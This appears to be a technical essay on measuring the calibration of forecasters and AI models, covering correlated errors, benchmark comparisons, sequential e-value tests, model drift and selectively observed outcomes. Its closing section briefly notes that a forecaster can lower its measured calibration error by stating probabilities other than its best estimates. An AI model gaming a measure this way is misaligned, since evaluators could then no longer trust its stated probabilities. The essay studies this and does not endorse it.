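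When two forecasters answer the same questions, the effects of shared luck and question difficulty partly cancel in the difference between their scores. In the 2024 results, the 95% intervals for the Brier scores of superforecasters (0.076 to 0.116) and the general public (0.101 to 0.141) overlapped, yet the paired difference had a p-value below 0.001. An estimate of one system's calibration involves no such difference, so the effects of shared luck do not cancel.

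The gap between AI systems and superforecasters has since closed or nearly closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported one-sided bootstrap p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. If the bootstrap understates the dependence between questions, the true uncertainty is larger and the systems remain statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Parity is a stronger claim and would need an equivalence test. The institute notes that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

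Metaculus adjusts for related questions more directly in its comparison of AI bots with professional forecasters. Its 2024 method gives an unrelated question a weight of 1 and each question in a group of N logically related ones a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). If we interpret a group's total weight as its effective sample size, we can work out the correlation that the formula implies:

| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied ρ |
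|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 |

The implied correlation falls as the group grows, for no obvious reason. This total weight has no upper limit, although the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ when ρ is constant. The 100 companies would get a total weight of 6.6, which is about twice their effective sample size of 3.2 but much closer to it than 100 is. Metaculus acknowledges that the choice of weights is partly subjective.

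Metaculus calculates a standard error by dividing the weighted standard deviation by the square root of the total weight. The weights also affect rankings. One bot rose from 13th to 6th on an interim leaderboard, partly because weighting made three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms count as one and a half.

Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the bot team trailed the professionals by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to +2.37. The summer gap was only 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), and its p-value of 0.935 implies an interval of roughly six points on either side, so either team could have been better. All the spring questions concerned events between January and May, and a surprise in those months could have affected questions that nobody would have grouped in advance. If the 99 questions carried only as much information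 as 50 independent ones, and the spring interval made no allowance for this, it should run from about −6.4 to +3.9.

A third benchmark, Prophet Arena, can group forecasts by event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduces it, builds bootstrap intervals from scores for either whole events or single markets. When several markets concern one event, the event-level intervals are safer, although they don't account for causes that several events share.

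### What an evaluator can learn without outcomes

Some errors are visible before anything happens. Suppose a system states probability a for an event and, when asked separately, probability b for its opposite. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the residuals add up to

(Y − a) + (1 − Y − b) = 1 − (a + b)

The outcome Y cancels, so if a + b averages 1.10, the stated probabilities are 0.05 too high on average across the two questions, whether or not a crisis occurs. Sampling error comes only from the choice of questions and the variation in replies. The same reasoning applies to any complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes. For example, ForecastBench asks about all four combinations of two events (both, neither, only the first, or only the second), and those probabilities should add up to 1.

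Cho and Koshiyama (2026) applied this kind of check to 16 language models in *OptimismBench*. They wrote 60 short scenarios and asked about opposite outcomes in separate prompts, such as how likely a student preparing for an exam was to pass and how likely not to pass. Their measure, Skew, is the sum of the two answers in percent, minus 100. Skew was positive for 14 models, highest for GLM-4.7-flash (+16.6), and negative only for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

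Half of Skew is the average bias per stated probability, which ranged from −3.9 to +8.3 percentage points. The 95% intervals extended about 3 points or less on either side for Skew, and therefore about 1.5 points or less for the average bias. An evaluator would need about 4,300 independent events with even odds to measure a mean residual that precisely from outcomes.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive Skew as optimism, but their formula can't show that. It simply adds the two answers, so overstating the chance of failure raises Skew as much as overstating the chance of success. Their averages from a smaller set of runs show the problem:

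| Model | Average for good outcomes | Average for bad outcomes | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

Skew is better understood as a measure of how much a model overstates probabilities in general than as a measure of optimism. The paper classes GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 as optimistic, although all three rated bad outcomes as more likely than good ones. In one exam scenario, GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, and the paper calls this response pessimistic because the two add up to only 92%.

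With that interpretation, the bias appears when a model has to judge a probability for itself, because Skew was zero for every model when a scenario stated the probability, such as an admission rate of 25%, or made it easy to calculate. Cho and Koshiyama also compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. The further training lowered Skew in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a base model's bias carries over to the chat version.

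Another consistency check uses the rule that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. The five models tested on this rule broke it in at most 10% of English cases. They did worse when the evidence for an outcome grew stronger or weaker in steps, moving their estimates in the wrong direction in 28% to 33% of cases. These rates measure how often the models were inconsistent, but not how far their probabilities were from the truth.

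Consistency checks can prove that a system is miscalibrated but not that it is calibrated. The absolute calibration error across the two opposite questions must be at least half the average excess, but it could be much larger. A model that states 90% for heads and 10% for tails on a fair coin is consistent, yet both probabilities are wrong by 0.4. Also, if a model's two probabilities add up to 1.10, all of the error could be in either one, so the check can't measure the bias of a product that uses only one of the questions.

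These checks also cannot show whether a system has judged a shared cause correctly. A system that gives each of the 100 companies a 5% chance of failure and a 95% chance of survival would pass, and so would one that gives each company 20% and 80%.

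## Forecasts made one after another

Forecasting in sequence can remove the problem that a shared cause creates. In the example of the 100 companies, a system that states 5% for all of them at once has a mean residual with a standard deviation of 0.12, because a crisis would affect them all. Suppose instead that the system learns each result before it forecasts the next. If the first company fails, the chance of a crisis rises from 10% to 82%, and the correct forecast for the second company rises to 34%. If the first company survives, the correct forecast for the second falls to 3.5%.

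The forecasts now change as evidence of a crisis comes in, so the residuals are no longer correlated. The mean residual has a standard deviation of only about 0.02, even though the failures are as dependent as before.

### Why feedback removes the correlation

Suppose a forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast and is calibrated given everything known so far. Each residual then has an expected value of zero given the past. Take two forecasts, i and a later one, j. By the time of forecast j, residual i is already a fixed number, so

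E[rᵢrⱼ] = E[rᵢ · E(rⱼ | past)] = E[rᵢ · 0] = 0

Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale difference sequence. Its terms may depend on each other in complicated ways, but they are uncorrelated. The variance of their sum is therefore the sum of their variances:

variance of Σ(Y − p) = expected value of Σ p(1 − p)

The evaluator doesn't have to define clusters or estimate ρ. In a long record, the ratio

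z = Σ(Y − p) / √(Σ p(1 − p))

is approximately standard normal if the forecasts are calibrated in this sense. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, attribute this test to a 1993 paper by Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid. The normal approximation requires the total of p(1 − p) to be fairly predictable in advance. In the company example it is not, because the total is about 24 in a crisis and about 1 otherwise, although the variance formula still holds.

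The argument goes back to *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), which applied it to weather forecasters who learn each day's outcome before forecasting the next. Dawid proved that such a forecaster, if their probabilities are consistent with one another, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. He found this troubling because these forecasters cannot doubt their long-run calibration, however bad their record. An evaluator can use the same mathematics without this problem by treating calibration as a hypothesis to test.

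Dawid's theorem also covers subsets of the forecasts, as long as the decision to include each forecast uses only information available before its outcome. An evaluator may therefore select forecasts by their stated probability, as in a reliability diagram, or only those that follow an error.

Such selections can reveal faults that don't show in the full record. Dawid considers a forecaster who has seen r successes in n trials and gives the next trial a success probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the success rate settles to a stable value, this forecaster will look calibrated over the full record. But if successes come in runs, the success rate on trials that follow a success will be higher than the stated probability.

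### Systems that never see the outcomes

Being calibrated given the past is a stronger standard than ordinary calibration. In a town where it rains on half of all days, the chance of rain might be 0.8 after a wet day and 0.2 after a dry one. One forecaster sees each day's weather and states 0.8 or 0.2 for the next day. Another never learns what happened and always states 0.5. Both are calibrated in the ordinary sense, but only the first is calibrated given the past.

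The first forecaster's residuals are uncorrelated, and over 100 days their mean has a standard error of 0.04. The second forecaster's residuals have a correlation of 0.6 one day apart, 0.36 two days apart, and so on. Their mean has a standard error of about 0.10, twice the 0.05 used to compute z. A 5% test based on z would reject this calibrated forecaster about a third of the time.

The second forecaster fails the stronger standard because its mean residual is +0.3 after wet days and −0.3 after dry ones. But this shows only that the forecaster lacked information.

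Most language models under evaluation are in the second forecaster's position, because they answer each question in a new conversation and never learn which earlier answers were right. Such a model cannot correct for its earlier errors, so a test that assumes feedback may reject it even if it is calibrated in the ordinary sense. The evaluator should check what the system could see before each forecast, especially if it can search the web, where it may find some outcomes but not others. If the system had no feedback, the evaluator should use the methods for clusters or the corrections for serial correlation below.

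### Forecasts that overlap

Even a forecaster who sees every outcome as it occurs can have correlated residuals if the forecasts reach several steps ahead. Suppose a system forecasts each day whether an event will happen a week later. When it makes Tuesday's forecast, it doesn't yet know the outcome of Monday's, and a surprise on Wednesday can increase the error in both forecasts.

Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, showed that if forecasts are made L steps ahead and are calibrated given the information available at the time, errors L or more steps apart are uncorrelated. When L = 1, the forecasts don't overlap, and the martingale argument applies directly.

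For the rainy town, we can work out how much the overlap costs. In each row of the table, the forecaster sees all past weather and states the correct probability:

| Days ahead | Stated probability if today is wet | Effective size of 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 39 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 26 |

For forecasts made seven days ahead, feedback hardly helps, and the forecaster's effective sample size is almost as low as the 25 for one who always states 0.5.

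Bröcker's example uses ensemble forecasts, each made up of several simulated futures. If an ensemble is calibrated, the real outcome is equally likely to take any rank among the simulations. He simulated a slowly changing quantity and made calibrated seven-member forecasts of it ten steps ahead. Over 100 steps, a standard test that treats the ranks as independent gave a p-value of 0.0019, low enough that a user of the test would wrongly reject the forecasts as uncalibrated. His test, which corrects for dependence, gave 0.72. The correction made less difference in a simulation of a moving fluid with forecasts 20 time units ahead, where one version of the test gave 0.33 with the correction and 0.27 without it.

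### Corrections for serial correlation

The simplest correction is to keep only every L-th forecast, which leaves uncorrelated residuals but discards most of the forecasts. Meteorologists and economists have developed several methods that keep all the forecasts, and each method has its own assumptions.

An effective sample size is the easiest of these to calculate. If the correlation between residuals is φ at one step, φ² at two steps and so on, N rows are worth about

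N · (1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

independent ones. For the forecaster who always states 0.5, φ is 0.6, and 100 rows are worth 25. The formula depends on the correlation fading in exactly this way. With the three-day forecasts, the correlation between neighbours is 0.55, and the formula gives 29 when the true figure is 39. Wilks derived corrections of this kind for the Brier score in 2010. Bröcker points out that they require explicit assumptions about how the forecasts are distributed and how they depend on each other.

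An autocorrelation-robust variance estimates the correlations from the record instead. Let cₗ be the average product of two residuals l steps apart, with c₀ as the average squared residual. If the forecasts are calibrated, then

variance of the mean residual ≈ (1/N) · [c₀ + 2(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_(L−1))]

Bröcker's test uses the same idea for ranks. It assumes that the pattern of dependence stays the same throughout the record, and that the record is long enough to estimate it. With L = 30 and 100 rows, the evaluator would be estimating 29 correlations from very little data. The result could be negative unless the evaluator gives less weight to the longer gaps. *Asymptotic variance of Brier (skill) score in the presence of serial correlation* (Lahiri and Yang, 2016) gives a robust variance for the Brier score that is valid if the serial correlation is weak.

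Block resampling applies the cluster bootstrap to time. The evaluator cuts the record into runs of consecutive rows and redraws whole runs. This preserves the dependence within each block but breaks it where blocks meet, so the blocks have to be much longer than the dependence lasts. For the forecaster who always states 0.5, the true design effect is 4:

| Days per block | Design effect the bootstrap captures | Blocks in 100 days |
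|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 5 |

Longer blocks capture more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to resample, and resampling five blocks is no more reliable than resampling five documents. The method also assumes that any stretch of the record could have occurred at any other time.

Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, build consistency bars for reliability diagrams from surrogate series. They study forecasts that give a whole distribution, for example of tomorrow's wind speed, and record where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. If the forecasts are calibrated, these positions are spread evenly over the scale, but they can still be correlated over time, as Pinson and colleagues illustrate with about 1,000 hours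 of wind at a Danish offshore wind farm. The surrogate series therefore have both the even spread that calibration requires and the serial correlation found in the record. In simulations, the resulting bars had much better coverage than bars that assume independence, but the method depends on how well the correlation is estimated.

Pinson and colleagues suggest that independence may be an acceptable assumption for yes-or-no events, because rows with the same stated probability may be scattered across the period. This reasoning is doubtful for a system that states only a few different probabilities. The forecaster who always states 0.5 puts every row in the same bin. With 100 days, the consistency bar should run from about 0.30 to 0.70, instead of the 0.40 to 0.60 that independence would give.

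Lai and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each forecast with the true probability of the event just before its outcome, given everything that had happened by then. The differences between the outcomes and these probabilities form a martingale difference sequence, no matter how far ahead the forecast was made or what the forecaster knew. Nobody observes these probabilities, but the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is never more than 1/4. A cautious 95% interval for the average gap between forecast and probability is therefore the mean residual plus or minus 0.98/√N, a margin of about 0.10 for 100 forecasts.

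This interval describes only the period in the record. If the town has an unusually wet month, a constant forecast of 0.5 is too low for that month, and the gap counts as an error even though the forecaster is calibrated in the long run. The approach is better suited to comparing forecasts. Lai and colleagues applied it to US National Weather Service rain forecasts for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009. One-day forecasts had a Brier score of 0.125, and two-day forecasts were worse by 0.021, plus or minus 0.010.

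### Betting against the forecaster

Evaluators who monitor a system over time usually check the results as they come in, and may stop when something seems wrong, rather than wait for a fixed number of outcomes. Ordinary tests aren't valid when used this way, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator runs a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first rejection, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%.

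E-values solve this problem by treating the test as a series of bets against the forecaster. Before each outcome, the evaluator picks a probability q that differs from the stated probability p. The evidence is then multiplied by

- q/p if the answer is right or the event happens
- (1 − q)/(1 − p) if not

If p is correct, the expected value of this factor is p · (q/p) + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1, so the bet is fair. The factor is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecaster is calibrated. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022) state in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* that essentially every e-value for a single yes-or-no forecast has this form.

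The evaluator starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it by the factor from each new outcome. If the forecaster is calibrated given the past, the expected value of this running product never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the product ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. This is because the product grows like money staked on fair bets. If many evaluators each started with one dollar and stopped on reaching 20 dollars, and more than one in 20 got there, the whole group would average more than a dollar each, which fair bets don't allow. An evaluator can therefore check the product after every outcome and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as it reaches 20.

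For example, suppose a model states 0.9 for every answer and the evaluator bets on 0.8. Each right answer multiplies the evidence by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89, and each wrong one by 0.2/0.1 = 2. After 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the e-value is

(0.8/0.9)⁸⁰ × 2²⁰ ≈ 85

which is well past the threshold of 20. If every fifth answer was wrong, the evidence would have crossed the threshold at the 70th answer, and the evaluator could have stopped there.

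This freedom makes the evidence weaker. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so an e-value of 85 gives a p-value of about 0.012. An exact one-sided test planned in advance for 100 answers would give 0.002.

The choice of q also matters. If the share of right answers matches the model's true accuracy, the e-value after 100 answers is:

| True accuracy | E-value after 100 answers |
|---|---|
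| 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 85 |
| 0.70 | 280,000 |

A bet on 0.8 detects severe overconfidence well, but it is almost useless against a model that is right 85% of the time, and it can't detect underconfidence at all. To cover both directions, the evaluator can average the e-values from bets on 0.8 and 0.95, because the average is also an e-value. In the example, this would give an e-value of 42 instead of 85.

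The evaluator can also change q over time, as long as each choice uses only earlier outcomes and the current stated probability. Henzi and colleagues estimate q from past data with isotonic regression, which is also used in CORP reliability diagrams. They propose their test as a replacement for the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a standard check that compares expected and observed counts in bins. For one set of predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, the older test gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, depending on how the bins were chosen. The new test does not require choosing bins, but it detected miscalibration less often in simulations.

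If a model states a probability of exactly 1 and is wrong, the factor is infinite, and that one error is enough to reject calibration with certainty. This is mathematically correct, but a model that writes "100%" may be rounding. An evaluator who wants to allow for rounding could decide in advance to read "100%" as 0.995.

### When the bets share an outcome

The guarantee for the running product holds only for forecasts that are calibrated given the past, so it fails for a system that never sees the outcomes. In the rainy town, the forecaster who always states 0.5 is calibrated in the ordinary sense, but an evaluator who bets against it using a 0.8 chance of rain after wet days and 0.2 after dry ones would typically have an e-value above 200 million after 100 days.

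Repeated answers to one question cause the same problem. Suppose a model answers each question ten times, gives the same answer every time, states 0.9, and is right on 90% of questions. Its ten wrong answers to the first question it misses multiply the evidence by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If that happens within the first four questions, which has a 34% chance, the evidence passes 20 and the evaluator wrongly rejects calibration. The evaluator can avoid this by averaging the factors within each question and multiplying only across questions, so that a question with ten wrong answers multiplies the evidence by only 2.

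In the bin from the invented evaluation, the stated probability is 0.85 and 312 of the 400 answers are right. With a bet on 0.75, the e-value depends heavily on the unit that the evaluator treats as independent:

| Factors multiplied across | E-value |
|---|---|
| 400 rows | 370 |
| 40 questions | 3.0 |
| 8 documents | 1.4 |

Only the first result passes the threshold of 20, and it is invalid because it treats repeated answers as separate bets. The other two agree with the earlier intervals for questions and documents, which included zero.

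Forecasts made on the same date can be handled similarly, with one average factor per date. In *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) take a comparable approach to wind forecasts across Europe, condensing each day's map into a single number, such as the average wind speed, and testing the resulting series over time.

### Bets on longer horizons

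If forecasts reach h steps ahead, the evaluator must place new bets before earlier ones have settled, so multiplying all the bets' factors together is no longer valid. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, split the record into h interleaved series. With daily forecasts for a week ahead, one series contains the forecasts for Mondays, another those for Tuesdays, and so on. Within each series, every bet settles before the next one begins. The evaluator multiplies the factors within each series and averages the h products.

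This average is a valid e-value at a date fixed in advance. It does not allow the evaluator to stop at any time, because partial news about the pending forecasts could influence the decision. Arnold and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this:

- After deciding to stop, wait for the h − 1 pending outcomes and include them.
- Average the highest value that each series has reached so far, and divide by e · ln(h), where e is 2.718. For h = 12, the average then has to reach 135 instead of 20.
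- Multiply the current e-value by the smallest factor that any pending bet could produce.

The third correction has little effect if the bets are mild. With a stated probability of 0.9 and a bet on 0.8, the worst factor is 0.89, so the threshold rises only from 20 to 22.5. But if a pending bet could produce a factor near zero, the correction would cancel most of the evidence.

Splitting the record weakens the evidence under all three. Suppose the 100 answers in the earlier example were forecasts for a week ahead, with the errors spread evenly over the seven series. Each series would have about 14 forecasts, and the e-value would be about 1.9 instead of 85. Reaching 20 would take about 70 forecasts per series, or nearly 500 in all.

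### Results from weather and inflation forecasts

Arnold and colleagues tested forecasts of whole distributions by betting on where each outcome would fall within its forecast distribution. In simulations with 360 forecasts, their tests were about as powerful as established ones if the evaluator stopped as soon as the evidence crossed the threshold. An evaluator who checked the evidence only after the last forecast detected miscalibration less often than one who used an established test.

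They then applied the method to five years of forecasts for 22 German weather stations. At Schwerin, the e-value for one-day wind forecasts passed 10 million by the end of 2011 and then fell almost to zero. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias changed, so bets based on earlier data began to lose. Over the whole period the two biases nearly cancelled, and a histogram of the results looked close to calibrated. The later fall in the e-value is not evidence of calibration, and the 2011 rejection is still valid because a calibrated forecaster has at most a one in 10 million chance of ever reaching an e-value that high.

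At Helgoland, an island in the North Sea, the evidence that the one-day temperature forecasts were miscalibrated grew mainly in the first half of each year. The forecasts were biased from January to June and fairly well calibrated from July to December. A single figure for the whole record would not have shown this seasonal difference.

In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied the same method to nine forecasting models for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. They compared the e-values with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard check that uses the whole record at once.

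Most of the miscalibration was concentrated in a few episodes. For the euro area, a model that summarises many economic series in a few common factors had an e-value near 1 at the one-month horizon for most of the record. The e-value rose sharply from late 2022, eventually reaching about 10 million, because the model's forecasts understated the uncertainty during the surge in inflation. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the full record of the same forecasts gave a p-value of 0.815, so it did not reject the model. In the United States, the e-values of a more complex group of models, Bayesian vector autoregressions, rose sharply in the financial crisis of 2008–2009. The full-record test did not reject these models at one month either.

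One-month forecasts suit this method because a model can use each month's inflation figure before making the next forecast. If evidence against calibration keeps growing through a crisis, the model therefore failed to adjust after its first misses. Nine models, three regions and four horizons gave 108 comparisons, so a threshold of 100 could produce about one false alarm even if every model were calibrated, but chance can't plausibly explain values in the millions.

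The e-values did not always detect more miscalibration than the ordinary test. For one-month euro-area forecasts from a machine-learning model, the ordinary test rejected calibration with a p-value of 0.004, while the e-value briefly reached 100 and then was below 1 for most of the period. At longer horizons, several e-values stayed flat where the ordinary test gave small p-values. Grob and colleagues attribute some of this to the sequential test's loss of power, which is plausible because a 12-month horizon leaves only about 14 euro-area forecasts in each interleaved series. But the ordinary test does not account for the overlap between forecasts, so some of its rejections at those horizons may be false alarms like the one in Bröcker's example.

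## Systems and questions that change during the measurement

The wind forecasts for Schwerin erred first in one direction and then in the other, so the record as a whole looked nearly calibrated. An AI system can produce the same pattern when its developer updates it. Suppose a model states 0.8 for every answer and gives 200 independent answers in each of two months, with an update in between:

| Period | Right answers | Mean residual | 95% interval |
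|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 140 of 200 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Second month | 180 of 200 | +0.10 | +0.06 to +0.14 |
| Both months pooled | 320 of 400 | 0.00 | −0.04 to +0.04 |

The pooled record would pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.05, although the model was off by 0.10 in both months. More data of the same kind would only narrow the interval around zero.

The pooled figure correctly describes how the stated probabilities compared with outcomes over the two months combined, but it does not describe either version of the model. It also depends on how many rows each version contributed. With 300 rows from the first month and 100 from the second, it would be −0.05. An evaluator making a claim about future versions has a sample of two versions.

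The binned ECE is also zero here, because both versions' answers fall in the same bin. It could reveal the errors only if the two versions stated different probabilities.

The process that produces a record can also stop being fixed because the questions change or because the chance that an answer gets an outcome changes, and each problem needs its own remedy.

### Changes in the system

Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that developers often update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

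The remedy is to record the model version with every row of data and estimate calibration separately for each version. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends fixing the model version and settings where possible, and rerunning a fixed set of audit questions whenever they change. The evaluator may not know when a model behind an API changes, so scheduled reruns are also necessary.

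An audit set has to be fairly large. With 200 independent questions, a residual variance of 0.16, and a correlation of 0.6 between answers to the same question, the difference in mean residual between two runs has a standard error of 0.025. The mean residual would then have to change by at least about 0.07 for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to show how much apparent drift is noise.

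A system's settings matter as much as its version. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice that was partly harmful. The model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew when reasoning was switched off, but barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful when it was switched on. Kaplan measured behaviour and not calibration, but an evaluator should still treat each reasoning setting as a separate version.

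A system that keeps a memory changes with every exchange. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three models to elaborate on their answers over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by an average of 0.032, measured on only 15 questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions in five separate sessions, its ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005. Harshavardhan calls this a natural improvement, but a model can't learn from sessions that aren't in its memory. The fall probably reflects a problem with the measurement, which makes the paper's calibration results harder to trust than its confidence results. An evaluator can keep memory from changing the system during the test by clearing it before each question. If the product keeps its memory, the evaluator should estimate calibration separately for each turn.

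### Changes in the questions

Suppose a system states 0.8 for every answer and is right on 85% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones. In a month when three quarters of the questions are easy, its mean residual is zero. In a month when a quarter are easy, its mean residual is −0.10, although the system hasn't changed.

The evaluator can remove this effect by choosing a mix of questions and reweighting each month to match it. With equal shares of easy and hard questions, both months give −0.05. Reweighting costs some precision. If the second month has 50 easy questions and 150 hard ones, each easy row gets a weight of 2 and each hard row a weight of 2/3. The effective sample size is

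(Σ weights)² / Σ (weights²) = 200² / 267 = 150

When questions differ in several ways, the evaluator can use standard weighting methods such as those compared in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026). Raking, for example, adjusts the weights until the share of each category matches a target. Weighting cannot make up for a kind of question missing from the record. Half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulate come from one database of armed conflicts, so an estimate for a mix with few conflict questions would rely mostly on the other half.

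Reweighting works only if the success rate for each kind of question stays the same. EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated that risk as conditions changed. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% but deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The formula stayed the same and patients' recorded risk factors had worsened, so patients with similar risk factors were evidently dying less often. Reweighting old cases can't correct for that, so the evaluator needs recent outcomes.

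A model can drift in this way and still discriminate well. The same paper describes kidney injury models that increasingly overestimated risk over nine years while their AUROC stayed near 0.75.

### Outcomes for only some cases

Often we observe outcomes for only some cases, and the reason can be related to the outcomes themselves. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, and medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias.

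Let a be the chance that a right answer gets an outcome and b the chance that a wrong one does. If the true success rate is π, the observed rate will be

π·a / (π·a + (1 − π)·b)

Suppose users report every wrong answer but only half of the right ones. A calibrated system that states 0.8 will then seem right only 67% of the time. If users instead reported every right answer but only half of the wrong ones, it would seem right 89% of the time. Collecting more reports at the same rates wouldn't correct the bias in either case.

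Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated the effect of seeing only some cases, using a perfectly calibrated model and 10,000 cases. When the outcome affected which cases were visible, the model looked miscalibrated. When only the model's inputs affected visibility, it still looked calibrated, but measures of discrimination changed. The second result depends on the simulated model's probabilities being correct for every combination of inputs. A real system may be overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another, in which case selection by topic can also distort its measured calibration.

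The solution is to weight each visible case by one divided by its chance of being visible. That chance is usually unknown, so Corbin and colleagues suggest setting it deliberately. They consider a tool that advises doctors against laboratory tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, nobody sees the results the tool was most certain about, and its measured AUROC can be up to 20% too low. The tool should therefore withhold its advice at random, for example 5% of the time, and the evaluator should give the resulting outcomes a weight of 20. A product that sends only low-confidence answers for human review could do the same by also sending a random 5% of the rest.

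Without random checks, the evaluator can still calculate bounds. Suppose 180 of 200 answers have outcomes and 144 of those are right. The share of all 200 that are right is then between 72%, if the other 20 are all wrong, and 82%, if they are all right. For a stated probability of 0.8, the mean residual is between −0.08 and +0.02. These bounds don't account for sampling error.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows how to narrow such bounds when the people who decide which outcomes are recorded make different choices. Suppose answers are randomly assigned to two reviewers, who check different shares of them. If one reviewer's results imply a success rate between 0.70 and 0.90, and the other's imply one between 0.45 and 0.85, the true rate must be between 0.70 and 0.85.

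Sets of forecasting questions have a similar problem, because the people who compile them choose questions after the outcomes are known. For example, at least 10% of the questions in another dataset that Paleka and colleagues examined settled before their deadline. Questions written from old news articles are also biased. A company that closes gets less coverage afterwards, so question writers are less likely to ask about its later results.

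### Choosing a window

When calibration changes gradually, there are no separate versions to compare, so the evaluator has to decide how far back to look. A longer window provides more rows, but it includes outdated ones and so tracks change less closely.

Suppose a system gives ten independent answers a day, with a residual variance of 0.16, and its mean residual drifts by 0.002 a day. The table shows how well the average over each window estimates the current value:

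| Days in the window | Bias from drift | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| 60 | 0.059 | 0.016 | 0.061 |

The best window here is about 20 days. Han, Huang and Wang (2024) show in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* that the best length is proportional to the drift rate to the power of −2/3, so if the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be four times as long.

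The evaluator rarely knows the drift rate, so Han and colleagues choose the window from the data:

1. For each possible window, compute the average and an allowance for noise.
2. Compare that average with the average of every shorter window. If they differ by more than the two noise allowances combined, count the excess as a sign of drift.
3. Choose the window with the smallest sum of its largest excess and its own noise allowance.

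With high probability, the error is within a factor of the best window's error, and that factor grows slowly with the length of the record. This holds for both gradual drift and sudden changes. The proof assumes independent rows, so with repeated answers the noise allowance would have to account for the clustering.

Hospitals already use moving windows. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used a window of 2,000 COVID-19 patients that moved forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the model when miscalibration passed a threshold. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked best and was least sensitive to window length. A running e-value can serve as an alarm between updates, but it doesn't measure the size of the change.

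### Forecasters that respond to the measure

The changes described so far do not depend on how the evaluator measures calibration. A forecaster may also change its probabilities in response to the measure. On a finite record, it can sometimes lower its calibration error by stating probabilities that differ from its best estimates.

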